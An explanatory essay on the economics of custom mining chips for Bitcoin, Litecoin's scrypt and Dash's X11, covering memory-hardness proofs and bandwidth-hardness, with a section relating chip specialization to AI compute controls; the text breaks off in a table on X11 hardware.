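# Can algorithm design keep specialized hardware from gaining an advantage? The history of cryptocurrency mining and what it implies for AI compute controls

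## Why custom chips win at mining, and why some designers tried to prevent it

Cryptocurrency mining is the computation that networks such as Bitcoin use to agree on a shared record of payments. Instead of relying on a bank, computers around the world keep copies of Bitcoin's ledger, the blockchain, and about every ten minutes one of them adds a batch of transactions, called a block. Whoever adds the block collects newly issued bitcoins and the fees that users attach to their payments. Anyone can join under any number of names, so the method for choosing who adds the next block must not favor people who sign up many times. Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified person or group who launched Bitcoin in January 2009, chose a method called proof of work. Computers compete on a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve but little to check, and the first to solve it adds the next block.

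Early users solved Bitcoin's mining puzzle on home computers. The first Bitcoin ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits) arrived four years later. These chips could solve the puzzle and do nothing else, and ordinary machines soon earned less than their electricity cost. Since 2011, the designers of several other currencies have tried to write puzzles that would give custom chips little advantage. Their record is relevant to AI because governments and researchers want to limit or monitor the hardware that runs it, and some of their proposals also depend on what a chip can and cannot do efficiently.

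### The puzzle and its price

Bitcoin's puzzle uses SHA-256, a hash function that turns an input of any length into a 256-bit number. The number looks random, and nobody knows how to control it. A miner takes a short summary of the new block, appends a counter, runs SHA-256 twice and compares the result with a target. If the result is above the target, the miner changes the counter and tries again.

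The result has 64 hexadecimal digits. If the first digit must be zero, one result in 16 qualifies, so a miner needs 16 attempts on average. Requiring two leading zeros raises the average to 256 attempts, and requiring three raises it to 4,096. *SoK of Used Cryptography in Blockchain* (Raikwar, Gligoroski and Kralevska, 2019) gives the general formula. An attempt succeeds with probability T/2^256, where T is the target, so the expected number of attempts is 2^256/T. With sixteen leading zeros, the average is 2^64 attempts, or about 18 billion billion. Checking someone else's answer takes one attempt, whatever the target.

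Failed attempts bring a miner no closer to success, so the chance of finding the next block depends only on hash rate, the number of attempts per second. The total hash rate changes as people switch machines on and off. After every 2,016 blocks, two weeks' worth at the intended pace, the software resets the target so that blocks again arrive about every ten minutes (Taylor, *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware*, 2017). The difficulty, which measures how hard the target is to meet, started at 1, or roughly 4.3 billion attempts per block. In late July 2026 it stood at 126.23 trillion, and the whole network was making about 868 billion billion attempts a second (ChinaTechNews, *Bitcoin mining capitulation*, 2026). At that difficulty, a block takes about 5.4 × 10^23 attempts. An overclocked six-core desktop processor of the early 2010s, making 33 million attempts a second, would need about 500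 million years on average to find one.

Because of the adjustment, adding machines does not produce more coins. In July 2017 the network issued 1,800 bitcoins a day, and would have issued the same number with half or twice the hardware. Miners earn shares of a fixed sum, so a miner can only do better than the others by using less electricity per hash and spending less on hardware per hash.

We can work out how severe this gets from Taylor's figures for that month. At $2,500 a coin, the coins issued each day were worth $4.5 million, spread over 6 million terahashes per second (a terahash is a trillion attempts). One terahash per second of capacity earned about 75 cents a day. If electricity cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses in its *Methodology* for estimating Bitcoin's power demand, the leading ASIC machine, Bitmain's Antminer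 S9, used 12 cents of power a day for each terahash per second. AMD's 7970, one of the best graphics cards for mining, would have used about $500 a day for the same capacity.

### From home computers to ASICs

Mining moved from CPUs, the general-purpose processors of ordinary computers, to graphics cards (GPUs) in the autumn of 2010, when programmers released the first GPU mining software. Enthusiasts hung five cards over a cheap motherboard, and moved into warehouses when the heat and power bills became too much for their homes. Open-source designs for FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after purchase, appeared in June 2011. Taylor found them up to five times as energy-efficient as GPUs, though no cheaper per hash.

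They did not stay ahead for long. Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company that sold FPGA miners, began taking orders for an ASIC in June 2012 but fell behind schedule. ASICMiner, a Chinese venture, showed photographs of its chip that December. Avalon, based in Shenzhen, delivered the first machine to a customer on 30 January 2013, and it earned about 15 bitcoins on its first day. Measured from launch, Bitcoin's holding time was about three years and five months to the first specialized miner offered for sale and four years to the first one delivered. Because Bitcoin's puzzle was not designed to resist custom chips, these figures are a useful baseline for later puzzles.

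*The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (Song and Aste, 2020) lists the most energy-efficient hardware of each period. The table uses those figures, except in the last row, which gives the efficiency that the manufacturer Bitdeer (2026) announced for its newest machines.

| Hardware | Machine | Mining use or release | Joules per terahash | Gain over the CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
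| CPU | ARM Cortex A9 | from 2009 | 877,193 | 1 |
| GPU | ATI 5870M | from 2010 | 264,550 | 3 |
| FPGA | X6500 | 2011 | 43,000 | 20 |
| ASIC | Avalon, first batch | January 2013 | 9,351 | 94 |
| ASIC | Antminer S19 Pro | March 2020 | 30 | 29,000 |
| ASIC | SEALMINER A4 | April 2026 | 9.45 | 93,000 |

Bitmain's rival machine, the Antminer U3S23H, has almost the same efficiency, 9.5 joules per terahash, based on the figures in Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining ASIC Machines for 2026*.

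So the gain in hashes per joule since the first miners is about five orders of magnitude, though this depends a good deal on which CPU is the baseline. The ARM chip in the table is a low-power phone processor. *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013) puts CPU mining at the equivalent of 4 million joules per terahash, and *An Analysis of Energy Consumption and Carbon Footprints of Cryptocurrencies* (2022) puts it at 9 million. With those baselines, the gain is between 400,000-fold and 950,000-fold, closer to six orders of magnitude.

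Either way, the total combines the gain from specialization with thirteen years of progress in chip manufacturing, from the 130-nanometre generation in the earliest ASICs to 3 nanometres by 2024. That progress would have improved any chip. The specialization advantage is how many times more work a custom chip does per joule, or per dollar of hardware, than the best general-purpose chip. Measuring it requires comparing chips from the same manufacturing generation.

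*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) compares a Bitcoin server designed around a 28-nanometre custom chip with the AMD 7970, a graphics card that also uses a 28-nanometre chip. The custom design computes about 920 times as many hashes per joule and 590 times as many per dollar. These figures come from a model of a well-optimized server, and the first real products did worse. ASICMiner's chip beat the same card 40-fold on energy and only 4.4-fold on price, though it was made with a 130-nanometre process that was a decade out of date.

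### Where the advantage comes from

A SHA-256 hash takes 64 rounds of simple operations on 32-bit numbers (additions, bit rotations and logical operations), with each round depending on the one before. A double hash takes a few thousand operations. For each operation, a CPU must fetch and decode an instruction, find the operands and store the result. Much of the chip's area goes to circuits that speed up irregular programs by predicting which way a branch will go or reordering work while data arrives from memory. Mining is entirely regular, so those circuits use power for no benefit.

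A mining chip drops all of this. Designers typically lay out separate hardware for each of the 64 rounds, so that a new attempt enters the pipeline and a finished one leaves it at every tick of the clock. The chip has no instructions to decode, because the sequence of operations is fixed in its wiring. Rotating a number by a fixed amount takes an instruction on a CPU, but on the custom chip it only requires routing the wires differently. The puzzle needs almost no memory, so the chip needs no large caches and the board needs no memory chips.

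The rest of a custom chip's advantage comes from copying the hashing unit many times. Each attempt is independent of the others, so a designer can fill the chip with identical units that need no coordination. The 28-nanometre chip in *Moonwalk* has 769. Since no single attempt is urgent, the units can also run slowly at very low voltage, about half the normal 0.9 volts in this chip. Energy per operation falls roughly with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage alone saves nearly three-quarters of the energy. A GPU falls between a CPU and a custom chip. It has many arithmetic units and less control circuitry than a CPU, but it still has to run whatever program its owner loads.

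*HashCore* (Georghiades, Flolid and Vishwanath, 2019) argues that any puzzle that uses only some parts of a general-purpose processor encourages people to build a chip with only those parts. SHA-256 uses very few parts of the processor.

### When a custom chip pays

A large advantage does not by itself bring a custom chip into existence, because somebody has to pay for the design first. The one-time engineering cost covers engineers, software and above all the masks, the templates that print circuits onto silicon, and it falls due before the maker has a single chip to sell. Write E for that cost, g for the cost of a unit of work on the best general-purpose chip (hardware and electricity together), a for the same on the custom chip, and W for the work the maker expects the chip to do before it is obsolete. The chip pays when

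(g − a) × W > E.

Let S = g × W be the cost of the same work on general-purpose hardware, and let A = g/a be the custom hardware's advantage in total cost. The condition then becomes S × (1 − 1/A) > E. If A is 2, S must exceed 2E, the rule of thumb Khazraee and colleagues use. If A is in the hundreds, S need only be slightly larger than E.

They estimated that, at late-2016 prices, E for a Bitcoin chip ranged from $561,000 on an outdated 250-nanometre process to $6.45 million at 16 nanometres. Even the 250-nanometre chip would do the work at about a twelfth of a GPU's total cost. With the 250-nanometre figures, the formula gives an S of $610,000, which matches the threshold they report.

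Bitcoin itself was once a small coin. In July 2010 the price was 8 cents and the network issued 7,200 coins a day, worth $576, or about $210,000 a year. Miners as a group cannot keep spending more than they earn, so even a chip that took over all the mining for a year would have replaced at most $210,000 of GPU costs, a third of what was needed. By April 2011 the price had reached $1, and the network paid out $610,000 in under three months. By this rough estimate, a custom chip was worth making more than a year before anyone offered one. The delay probably reflects design time and doubts about whether the price would last.

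By July 2017 the whole Bitcoin network was earning $4.5 million a day, enough to cover the engineering cost of a 16-nanometre chip in a day and a half. But no single maker gets all of that, and a machine's earnings fall quickly as mining difficulty rises. Over Bitcoin's history up to then, difficulty had grown by an average of 13.7% every two weeks. Taylor calculated that at this rate a machine earns more than half of its lifetime coins in its first three months, and its lifetime total is only about 8.4 times what it earns in its first two weeks. If Bitcoin's price held, a maker whose machines began with 1% of the network would have collected about $630,000 in the first two weeks and $5.3 million over their lives. That is less than the engineering cost, even before paying for silicon and electricity. A maker starting with 5% would have collected $26 million. Bitcoin, the biggest coin, could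 therefore support custom chips at the most advanced process then in use, but not many makers of them.

A puzzle designer can try to reduce either A or W in the formula. Litecoin's scrypt aimed to shrink A by demanding memory, and Monero's RandomX by using every part of a CPU. For a rich coin, a small A is a weak deterrent. Even with an advantage of only 1.1, a custom chip pays off once S exceeds 11 times E, or $71 million for a 16-nanometre chip, and Bitcoin paid out that much in 16 days in 2017. But a small A does let owners of ordinary hardware stay in business after the custom chip arrives. Designers can cut W by threatening to replace the puzzle before the chip has earned back its cost. Replacing it takes a hard fork, a change to a blockchain's rules that old software rejects.

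### Why designers objected

Concern about hardware advantages in mining predates the ASIC. According to Colwell, who writes a blog on Bitcoin's history, Nakamoto worried in 2010 that mining on graphics cards would shut out newcomers who had only a CPU. The original idea of one CPU, one vote rested on the assumption that votes cost everyone about the same.

Custom chips break that assumption in two places. The first is among miners. Georghiades and colleagues argue that a proof-of-work system is secure only if an attempt costs all miners roughly the same, since miners with cheaper attempts can write or rewrite blocks for less money. If few people can buy the best machines, a few operations end up with most of the hash rate, and a group with more than half of it can reverse payments. Machines earn the most in their first weeks, so large operations negotiated to receive the first batches.

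The second is among manufacturers. ASICMiner's founders said they wanted to stop Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier and so controlling the blockchain. The market concentrated anyway. CCAF's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), which surveyed miners as of June 2024, found that Bitmain had made 82% of their hardware, weighted by hash rate, and the top three makers over 99%. Only 46 respondents answered that question, but the gap is too wide for sampling error to explain. Proto, a newer entrant, attributes the concentration to up-front costs, and says that one mistake in the last step before production can cost tens of millions of dollars. A maker with few rivals can charge well above cost or keep its best chips to mine with, and several did.

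There is also a case for allowing ASICs, and Georghiades and colleagues concede part of it, that ASICs do no harm if everyone can buy them at the same price. A specialized machine is useless for anything but mining, so its owner has a financial stake in the coin. Someone attacking a coin mined on GPUs can rent the hardware. In late 2018 an attacker did this to Vertcoin, which had gone to great lengths to keep out custom chips, and spent the same coins twice.

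Raikwar and colleagues called the first decade of cryptocurrencies a history of failed attempts to keep profitable ASICs away. In 2019 that was a fair account of which coins ended up with custom miners, but it leaves out the size of the advantage. A coin on which ASICs are twice as good as GPUs is in a very different position from Bitcoin, where their advantage is far larger.

### The same question for AI hardware

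An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, such as a data-center GPU or Google's TPU. The economics resemble those of mining. Khazraee and colleagues also modelled a 28-nanometre neural-network chip, and by their figures it would do about 116 times as much work per joule as an Nvidia K20X. That card dates from 2012, before Nvidia's GPUs had circuits for neural-network arithmetic, so the chip's advantage over a current GPU must be far smaller. Enough money is now at stake that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all have their own AI chip programs, according to the trade site Hashrate Index.

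A compute control is a rule or mechanism that limits or monitors who may use how much AI hardware, and for what. A government may ban the export of chips above a certain performance level. A manufacturer may build chips that limit certain uses. An inspector may give a data center a task that it can finish in time only if its chips are not secretly doing other work. Like a mining puzzle, each of these controls depends on an assumption about how much time or energy a computation takes on different chips, and a custom chip can make that assumption false.

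In both mining and AI, the question is whether a rule can depend on what hardware cannot do cheaply. The same break-even condition applies to both, except that a miner builds a chip only to save money, while a company or state trying to escape a control may value the escape itself and pay for a chip that would never recover its engineering cost in a market.

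## Litecoin's scrypt and the limits of memory-hardness proofs

The software engineer Charlie Lee launched Litecoin on 13 October 2011. It replaced Bitcoin's SHA-256, which needs almost no memory, with scrypt, which fills 128 KiB of memory on every attempt. An earlier coin, Tenebrix, had launched with scrypt on 26 September to keep out GPUs, according to notfx's *ASIC Resistance Timeline* (2019). Lee chose scrypt because he expected it to be more resistant to faster hardware, though not necessarily immune, according to *Should you buy an Alpha Technology ASIC for Litecoin mining* (2014). Custom chips arrived within two and a half years. Three years after that, cryptographers proved that scrypt is as memory-hard as a function can be, up to a constant factor. Most of this section explains why that proof is consistent with the arrival of custom chips.

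### A function for storing passwords

Scrypt comes from password storage. A careful website keeps only a hash of each password, so a thief who steals the file has to guess passwords, hash each guess and compare. Designers slowed this down by repeating a simple hash function thousands of times. In *Stronger Key Derivation via Sequential Memory-Hard Functions* (2009), Colin Percival pointed out that repetition alone gets weaker every year, because as circuits shrink, an attacker can fit more copies of the function on the same silicon, while the honest user still waits for a single one. Percival also explained, in a 2009 talk at BSDCan, a conference on the BSD operating systems, that the password functions in common use needed very little memory, which made them well suited to custom hardware.

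The remedy was to make each copy of the circuit larger by requiring more memory, since doubling a circuit's area halves the number that fit on a chip. Ordinary computers already have plenty of memory, and an attacker cannot simplify it the way a chip designer simplifies a processor.

Percival formalized this idea in two definitions. An algorithm is memory-hard if its memory use grows almost as fast as its number of operations, so that an algorithm with T operations uses at least on the order of T^(1−ε) memory, for an arbitrarily small ε. A function is sequential memory-hard if a memory-hard algorithm can compute it and no parallel machine can reduce the product of memory and time much below T². Doubling the running time of such a function also doubles its memory, so the attacker's hardware cost rises fourfold.

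The paper estimated the cost of building hardware that could crack a random eight-character password within a year. The estimate was $18,000 for PBKDF2, an older function set to take a tenth of a second on a laptop; $130,000 for bcrypt; and $4.8 million for scrypt. Each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but the ranking is more reliable than the individual figures.

### Filling an array and reading it back

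Scrypt has a size parameter N, a block-size parameter r and a mixing function H. In mining it runs as follows.

1. A function based on SHA-256 turns the block summary and counter into a starting block of data, V₀.
2. The machine fills an array: V₁ = H(V₀), V₂ = H(V₁), and so on up to V at position N−1. One more application of H gives a working value X.
3. The machine reads the array N times. Each time, it takes the remainder of X after division by N, calls that j, combines X with Vⱼ bit by bit (an exclusive-or), and applies H to get the new X.
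4. A last pass of the SHA-256-based function produces the result, which the miner compares with the target.

The reading order depends on the data. Nobody can know the next index j before finishing the current step, so a chip cannot fetch blocks ahead of time or discard the ones it will not need. If an attacker knew the order in advance, the memory cost would grow only as N^1.5 instead of N², a 32-fold difference before constants when N is 1,024.

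H consists of repeated calls to Salsa20/8, a small, fast mixing routine by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein. A block is 128 × r bytes, the full array takes 128 × N × r bytes, and one run of scrypt makes 4 × N × r calls to Salsa20/8.

### Trading memory for computation

A machine can store part of the array and recompute the missing blocks when it needs them. Suppose N = 8 and the machine keeps only V₀, V₂, V₄ and V₆. When the reading phase needs V₅, the machine computes H(V₄). If the eight reads are 5, 2, 7, 7, 0, 3, 6 and 4, four of them need missing blocks, and each of those takes one extra call to H. The run takes 8 calls to fill the array, 8 to read it and 4 to recompute missing blocks, or 20 instead of 16. Halving the memory makes this run take 25% longer.

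A machine that keeps every k-th block needs N/k blocks of memory and makes (k−1)/2 extra calls per read on average, for a total of 2N + N(k−1)/2 calls. Patterson (2015), in *The Proof-of-Work in Cryptocurrencies*, a guest post on a rival coin's blog, counted only the reading phase. That phase takes 1.5 times the work when the machine keeps every second block and twice the work when it keeps every third. Patterson suspected that scrypt ASICs might work this way.

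The product of memory and time falls from 2N² toward N²/2 as k grows, so this method can reduce it by at most a factor of four. Each extra call for a read needs the result of the one before, so more circuitry does not speed up the sequence of calls. But a miner does not need any single attempt to be fast, as long as the chip finishes many of them per second.

### What 128 KiB costs

Litecoin took its parameters, N = 1,024 and r = 1, from Tenebrix. They produce an array of 1,024 blocks of 128 bytes, or 128 KiB. Percival had used r = 8 throughout, with N = 16,384 for logins (16 MiB) and N = 1,048,576 for encrypting files (1 GiB). Litecoin's array is 128 times smaller than his array for logins and 8,192 times smaller than his array for files.

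Small parameters make scrypt results quick to check. Every computer that joins a network has to verify the network's history, and the only way to check a scrypt result is to run scrypt. On Percival's laptop, one run took 64 milliseconds at the login setting and 3.8 seconds at the file setting. Since the time grows with N × r, Litecoin's setting should take about half a millisecond, so a new node could check 100,000 blocks in under a minute. The same job would take almost two hours at the login setting and more than four days at the file setting.

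The same small array is cheap to put on a chip. Percival estimated that on a 130-nanometre process, a bit of SRAM, the fast memory that processors use as cache, takes 2.5 square micrometres, and a bit of DRAM, the denser kind in memory modules, takes 0.1. A Salsa20/8 circuit takes about 0.12 mm². Litecoin's array therefore needs 2.6 mm² of SRAM, which would have cost about 26 cents, or 0.1 mm² of DRAM, which would have cost about a cent. At the login setting, the SRAM for one hashing unit would cover 336 mm², the area of an entire large chip.

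Recomputation brings the silicon down further. The table applies those areas to the trade-off above, counting only the SRAM and one Salsa20/8 circuit.

| Blocks kept | Memory | Calls to H per attempt | Memory × time | Silicon area × time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 128 KiB | 2,048 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| every 2nd | 64 KiB | 2,560 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| every 4th | 32 KiB | 3,584 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| every 8th | 16 KiB | 5,632 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
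| every 16th | 8 KiB | 9,728 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

Storing only every eighth block gives the most attempts per square millimetre, a little over twice as many as storing every block. It also requires 2.75 times as much hashing per attempt, so the designer saves silicon but uses more electricity.

Watkins (2022) arrived at a similar design from the engineering side in *Scrypt Mining with ASICs*, a student project from 2014. One core needed about 13,000 logic gates and 128 KiB of memory. Reading SRAM took 0.75 nanoseconds, compared with about 60 for external DRAM, so keeping this memory in an on-chip cache removed most of the waiting that was supposed to make scrypt slow. Watkins estimated that each core could make 7,000 attempts per second at 1 GHz.

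### The first scrypt chips

GPUs were already about ten times as efficient as ordinary processors at scrypt, according to Patterson. Before any scrypt ASIC had shipped, CoinDesk's *Scrypt-based miners and the new cryptocurrency arms race* described such chips as difficult but "not impossible", and several companies were planning them. By 6 January 2014, *Should you buy an Alpha Technology ASIC for Litecoin mining* was discussing a purchase, so the first scrypt ASIC was on offer at most two years and three months after Litecoin's launch.

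The first scrypt chips to reach miners came from the Chinese company Gridseed. Its DualMiner, a USB stick with one chip, made 70,000 attempts per second (70 kH/s), and Crypto Mining Blog measured slightly more in a test. Gridseed followed it with a five-chip model that ran at 360 kH/s, and then with the Blade. The Blade had 80 chips, made 5.2 million attempts per second (5.2 MH/s) and drew about 140 watts (CryptoCoinsNews' *5.2 MH/s Scrypt Miner Review Gridseed Blade*).

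On 21 April 2014 Innosilicon (2014), another Chinese chip maker, announced volume shipments of its 28-nanometre A2, two years and six months after Litecoin's launch. By the same measure, Bitcoin's puzzle had resisted specialized chips for four years. The comparison slightly overstates Bitcoin's relative resistance, because by 2014 a mining-chip industry existed and Innosilicon had already sold a Bitcoin chip.

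Innosilicon said one A2 chip was almost twice as fast as the best graphics card and used 40 times less power. Taken literally, this implies a card that runs at about 0.9 MH/s and draws 400 watts.

| Hardware | Hash rate | Power | Attempts per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best GPU, as Innosilicon's comparison implies | 0.9 MH/s | 400 W | 2,300 |
| Gridseed Blade | 5.2 MH/s | 140 W | 37,000 |
| Innosilicon A2, complete machine | 88 MH/s | 750 W (rating of power supply) | 117,000 |
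| Innosilicon A2, chip alone | 1.6 to 1.8 MH/s | 10 to 13 W | 138,000 to 180,000 |

On these figures, the energy advantage was about 16 for the Blade, 50 for the complete A2 machine and up to 80 for the bare chip. The 400 watts looks high for a single card, and a manufacturer has reason to choose a comparison that favours its product, so about 40 is a safer estimate for the A2. Khazraee and colleagues put the advantage of a 28-nanometre Bitcoin machine at about 920, so scrypt, even with Litecoin's small array, seems to have cut the advantage by a factor of more than ten.

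The advantage per dollar is harder to estimate. The Register's *It's spade sellers who REALLY make a killing in a gold rush* (2014) gave a reseller price of $12,000 for Innosilicon's 88 MH/s machine, and $5,495 for a 150 MH/s machine that the Swedish company KnCMiner promised for later that year. At those prices, 0.9 MH/s cost about $120 from Innosilicon and $33 from KnCMiner, while the fastest graphics cards cost several hundred dollars.

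None of this saved the GPU miners, and The Register advised them to sell their cards on eBay. The break-even condition from the previous section shows why the chips came when they did. A chip with a tenfold advantage in total cost pays off once it replaces GPU work worth 1.11 times its engineering cost. Litecoin was issuing 28,800 coins a day, worth about $284,000 at the late April 2014 price of $9.85, or $8.5 million a month. That is more than the $6.45 million engineering cost of a 16-nanometre Bitcoin chip, which uses a newer and more expensive process than the Litecoin chips did.

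### The proof that came later

When Litecoin launched, the claim that scrypt was memory-hard rested on a proof in Percival's paper. The proof was wrong because it did not account for what an attacker might have computed and saved about the mixing function before the reading phase began. Alwen, Chen and colleagues later proved the claim by a different method in *Scrypt is Maximally Memory-Hard* (2017).

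They also used a better measure of memory, cumulative memory complexity, which Alwen and Serbinenko had introduced in 2015. It adds up the memory in use at each step, whereas Percival had multiplied peak memory by running time. If a function needs 100 MB for one second and 1 MB for each of nine other seconds, Percival's measure gives 1,000 MB-seconds and cumulative memory complexity gives 109. The lower figure is more realistic because an attacker can start ten copies a second apart, so that their peaks fall at different moments, and run them all in 109 MB.

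Scrypt scores high because storing fewer blocks makes each read proportionally slower. If an attacker stores p evenly spaced blocks, a random read lands on average n/(2p) steps past the nearest stored one (n is the N of the earlier sections). Memory times time for that read is p × n/(2p) = n/2, whatever p is. With n reads and w bits per block, the total is about n²w/2.

Turning this into a proof took more work, because an attacker can discard most of its memory once it learns which block the next read needs, then refill it later. Alwen and colleagues addressed this by considering the steps before each read. If the attacker answers a read within t steps, it must have held about n/(2t) blocks when the read became known. One step earlier it must have held at least n/(2(t+1)), since it could have rebuilt no more than one step's worth in between, and the same reasoning applies to earlier steps.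 Adding these up over the t steps before the read gives about 0.35n block-steps, however the attacker schedules its memory. An attacker can also store arbitrary information instead of whole blocks, and ruling out any large benefit from that weakens the bound by a further constant factor.

The theorem, for n at least 2, is that any attacker who computes scrypt correctly has, except with tiny probability,

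cumulative memory > (1/25) × n² × (w − 4 log₂ n).

The result holds in an idealized model, the parallel random oracle model, in which H returns random outputs, the attacker may call it any number of times at once, and other computation is not counted. Scrypt is "maximally" memory-hard in the sense that no function that runs in n steps can do better than order n²w, because n steps can fill at most n blocks.

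### Energy

The theorem concerns memory held over time, which tracks how much silicon an attacker has to buy. Ren and Devadas (2017), in *Bandwidth Hard Functions for ASIC Resistance*, called memory-hardness an incomplete solution because a miner buys a chip once but pays for electricity as long as it runs. Holding data can take little electricity, and an unplugged hard disk stores terabytes without using any. Georghiades and colleagues make the same criticism of scrypt and of Equihash, the memory-hard puzzle that Zcash uses.

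Moving data does use energy, and about as much on a custom chip as on a CPU, because both buy similar memory chips and talk to them over similar wires. So Ren and Devadas wrote the energy of a computation as

energy = c_b × B + c_r × R,

where B is the data moved between the chip and external memory, R is the data hashed, and the two coefficients are the cost of each. They measured a 22-nanometre Intel laptop processor and took the custom chip's figures from published estimates and from the specification of Bitmain's Antminer S9.

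| Nanojoules per byte | CPU | Custom chip |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data to or from external memory | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hashing with SHA-256 | 30 | 0.0012 |
| Encrypting with AES, using the CPU's built-in circuit | 1.5 | assumed no better than SHA-256 |

For plain SHA-256, a CPU spends 30 nanojoules per byte and a custom chip spends 0.0012, a 25,000-fold advantage for the chip. If every hashed byte also has to come from external memory, the figures become 30.5 and 0.3, and the advantage falls to about 100-fold. No design of this kind that hashes with SHA-256 can get below that, because the CPU still spends 30 nanojoules on arithmetic that takes the chip almost no energy. With AES in place of SHA-256, the limit drops to 6.7-fold.

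A bandwidth-hard function keeps the chip's energy advantage within a constant factor of this limit. Memory-hardness does not guarantee this. Ren and Devadas give an example of a memory-hard function that needs a large array but works on it in clusters, so a chip can load one batch into its cache and do many steps on it before fetching the next. This reduces memory traffic, and the chip's advantage grows with the logarithm of its cache size.

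Scrypt's random reading order has no such clusters. For each read, the chip either fetches the block from external memory or recomputes it from data stored on the chip. If recomputing takes more energy than fetching, the chip will fetch, and it will spend c_b on at least half of the reads. The energy advantage is then at most (2c_b + 3c_r)/(0.5c_b), with the CPU's coefficients in the numerator and the chip's in the denominator. This ceiling is 37 with the AES figures from the table and about 600 with SHA-256. Scrypt uses Salsa20/8 instead, so the exact ceiling for Litecoin's function is unknown, but scrypt is bandwidth-hard when its array is large enough.

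The first version of this result assumed that the chip always fetches whole blocks. In *Bandwidth-Hard Functions* (2024), Blocki, Liu and colleagues removed this assumption and proved that computing scrypt takes energy at least of order n × c_b. All of these bounds depend on memory traffic continuing to use a lot of energy. In *Attacking Memory-Hard scrypt with Near-Data-Processing*, Choe, Moreshet and colleagues argue that memory chips with built-in logic could reduce that energy by doing the computation next to the data.

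### Litecoin's numbers in the theorems

Litecoin's array is too small for the guarantee to cover real mining chips. Recomputing a block takes more energy than fetching it only if the array is more than about 2 × c_b/c_r times as large as the chip's cache, using the chip's coefficients. With the figures above, that is 500 times. Litecoin's array has 1,024 blocks, so the guarantee covers only chips whose cache holds no more than two blocks, or 256 bytes. Any real mining chip has far more cache than that and can hold the whole array.

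The bound from Blocki and colleagues leads to the same place. They also derived an energy bound directly from cumulative memory. A chip that runs for t steps must on average have (cumulative memory)/(t × w) blocks in use. If m blocks fit on the chip, the rest must travel to external memory, and that traffic costs at least

(cumulative memory/(t × w) − m) × c_b.

This expression is zero or negative for a chip that keeps all 1,024 of Litecoin's scrypt blocks in its own SRAM, so the bound is correct but does not constrain that chip.

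The constants matter as well. With n = 1,024 and w = 1,024, the bound in Alwen and colleagues comes to about 41 million bit-steps per attempt. Averaged over the 2,048 steps of an ordinary run, that is 2.5 kB. The best simple strategy, the evenly spaced one, needs about 32 KiB. The true requirement is probably much nearer to that, but the theorem does not rule out a chip with a fiftieth of Litecoin's nominal memory. At Percival's file setting, the same formula guarantees an average of 21 MB per attempt, which is too much memory for a chip with hundreds of hashing units.

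A proven lower bound on cumulative memory sets a minimum on what an attacker must spend on silicon. Because the proof covers only the attacker, it does not establish how the custom chip's cost compares with the GPU's. At Litecoin's 128 KiB, the minimum was a few cents of silicon per unit.

A larger array would have helped, and Vertcoin tried one. It started with N = 4,096, or 512 KiB, and planned to double N at intervals, on the theory that nobody would design a new ASIC every year (Patterson). By December 2014 it had switched to a different function, according to notfx. Even at 512 KiB, the energy guarantee would have covered only chips with eight blocks of cache.

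Under the 500-fold rule, Litecoin would have needed an array of about 62 MiB to make 128 KiB of on-chip memory useless. Checking one block would then take a quarter of a second on Percival's laptop, and checking 100,000 blocks would take about seven hours. A chip maker could respond with a larger cache, and Litecoin would have to enlarge the array again. Checking a block in scrypt takes exactly the same work as one mining attempt, so increasing the memory miners need also increases the memory and time everyone needs to check a block. Later designs, including Equihash and Ethereum's Ethash, a puzzle limited by memory bandwidth, separated the memory needed for mining from the work of checking.

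## Chains of many hash functions: Dash's X11 and Ravencoin's X16R

While Litecoin relied on memory to hold back custom chips, other designers ran many ordinary hash functions one after another, each taking the previous one's output as its input. They bet that a chip maker would need a circuit for every function in the chain and would decide the job cost too much. Checking an answer still takes only one pass through the chain, which is quick and needs almost no memory.

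Scrypt's adopters hoped to lower A, the custom chip's cost advantage, in the break-even condition S × (1 − 1/A) > E. Chaining many hash functions is instead meant to raise E, the one-time engineering cost.

### From six functions to eleven

Patterson traces the idea to Sifcoin, a small 2013 coin that chained six hash functions from the public competition NIST, the US standards agency, held to choose the SHA-3 standard. Each function seemed to need its own chip. The chain was also a hedge, because a shortcut for one function would leave the other five intact. Quark, a copy of Sifcoin, made the design popular.

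Evan Duffield's Darkcoin, later renamed Dash, extended the chain to eleven functions in X11. According to Dash's *Features*, miners found the first block on 18 January 2014. *Time-Variant Proof-of-Work Using Error-Correction Codes* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2020) describes how a miner feeds the block summary and a counter into the first function, BLAKE, then passes the result through BMW, Grøstl, JH, Keccak, Skein, Luffa, CubeHash, SHAvite, SIMD and ECHO. The miner then compares ECHO's output with the target. The order of the functions is the same for every block.

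At first only CPUs mined X11. Difficulty jumped in April 2014, and users suspected that somebody had written a private GPU mining program. They raised money for a public one, and within a month the network's hash rate was ten times higher. Patterson estimated the GPU's advantage over a CPU at fivefold, compared with tenfold for scrypt, so X11 narrowed the gap between the two kinds of ordinary hardware.

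### The first X11 chips

On 18 April 2016, ForkLog's *ASIC Mining Makes It to Dash* reported that two Chinese manufacturers, DualMiner and PinIdea, had announced the first X11 ASICs. X11 had therefore lasted two years and three months before the first known specialized miner, about as long as Scrypt had lasted before its first ASIC was offered for sale.

A third company, iBeLink, delivered the first machines to buyers in a batch of 50, according to a miner's post, *The x11 ASIC Race Has Begun*. Baikal was selling a small machine by that August. Bitcoinist's *Review of the Baikal 150 MHS X11 DASH ASIC Miner* measured its power draw at 39 to 42 watts, in line with the maker's figure.

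The table assumes a GPU baseline of 10 million attempts per second (10 MH/s) at 150 watts, roughly what a good mid-range card managed in 2015. X11 speeds on graphics cards varied a good deal with the mining software. If a better card did twice as well, the figures in the last column would halve.

| Hardware | Date | Hash rate | Power | MH per joule | Gain over the 2015 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
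| Graphics card (assumed) | 2015 | 10 MH/s | 150 W | 0.07 | 1 |
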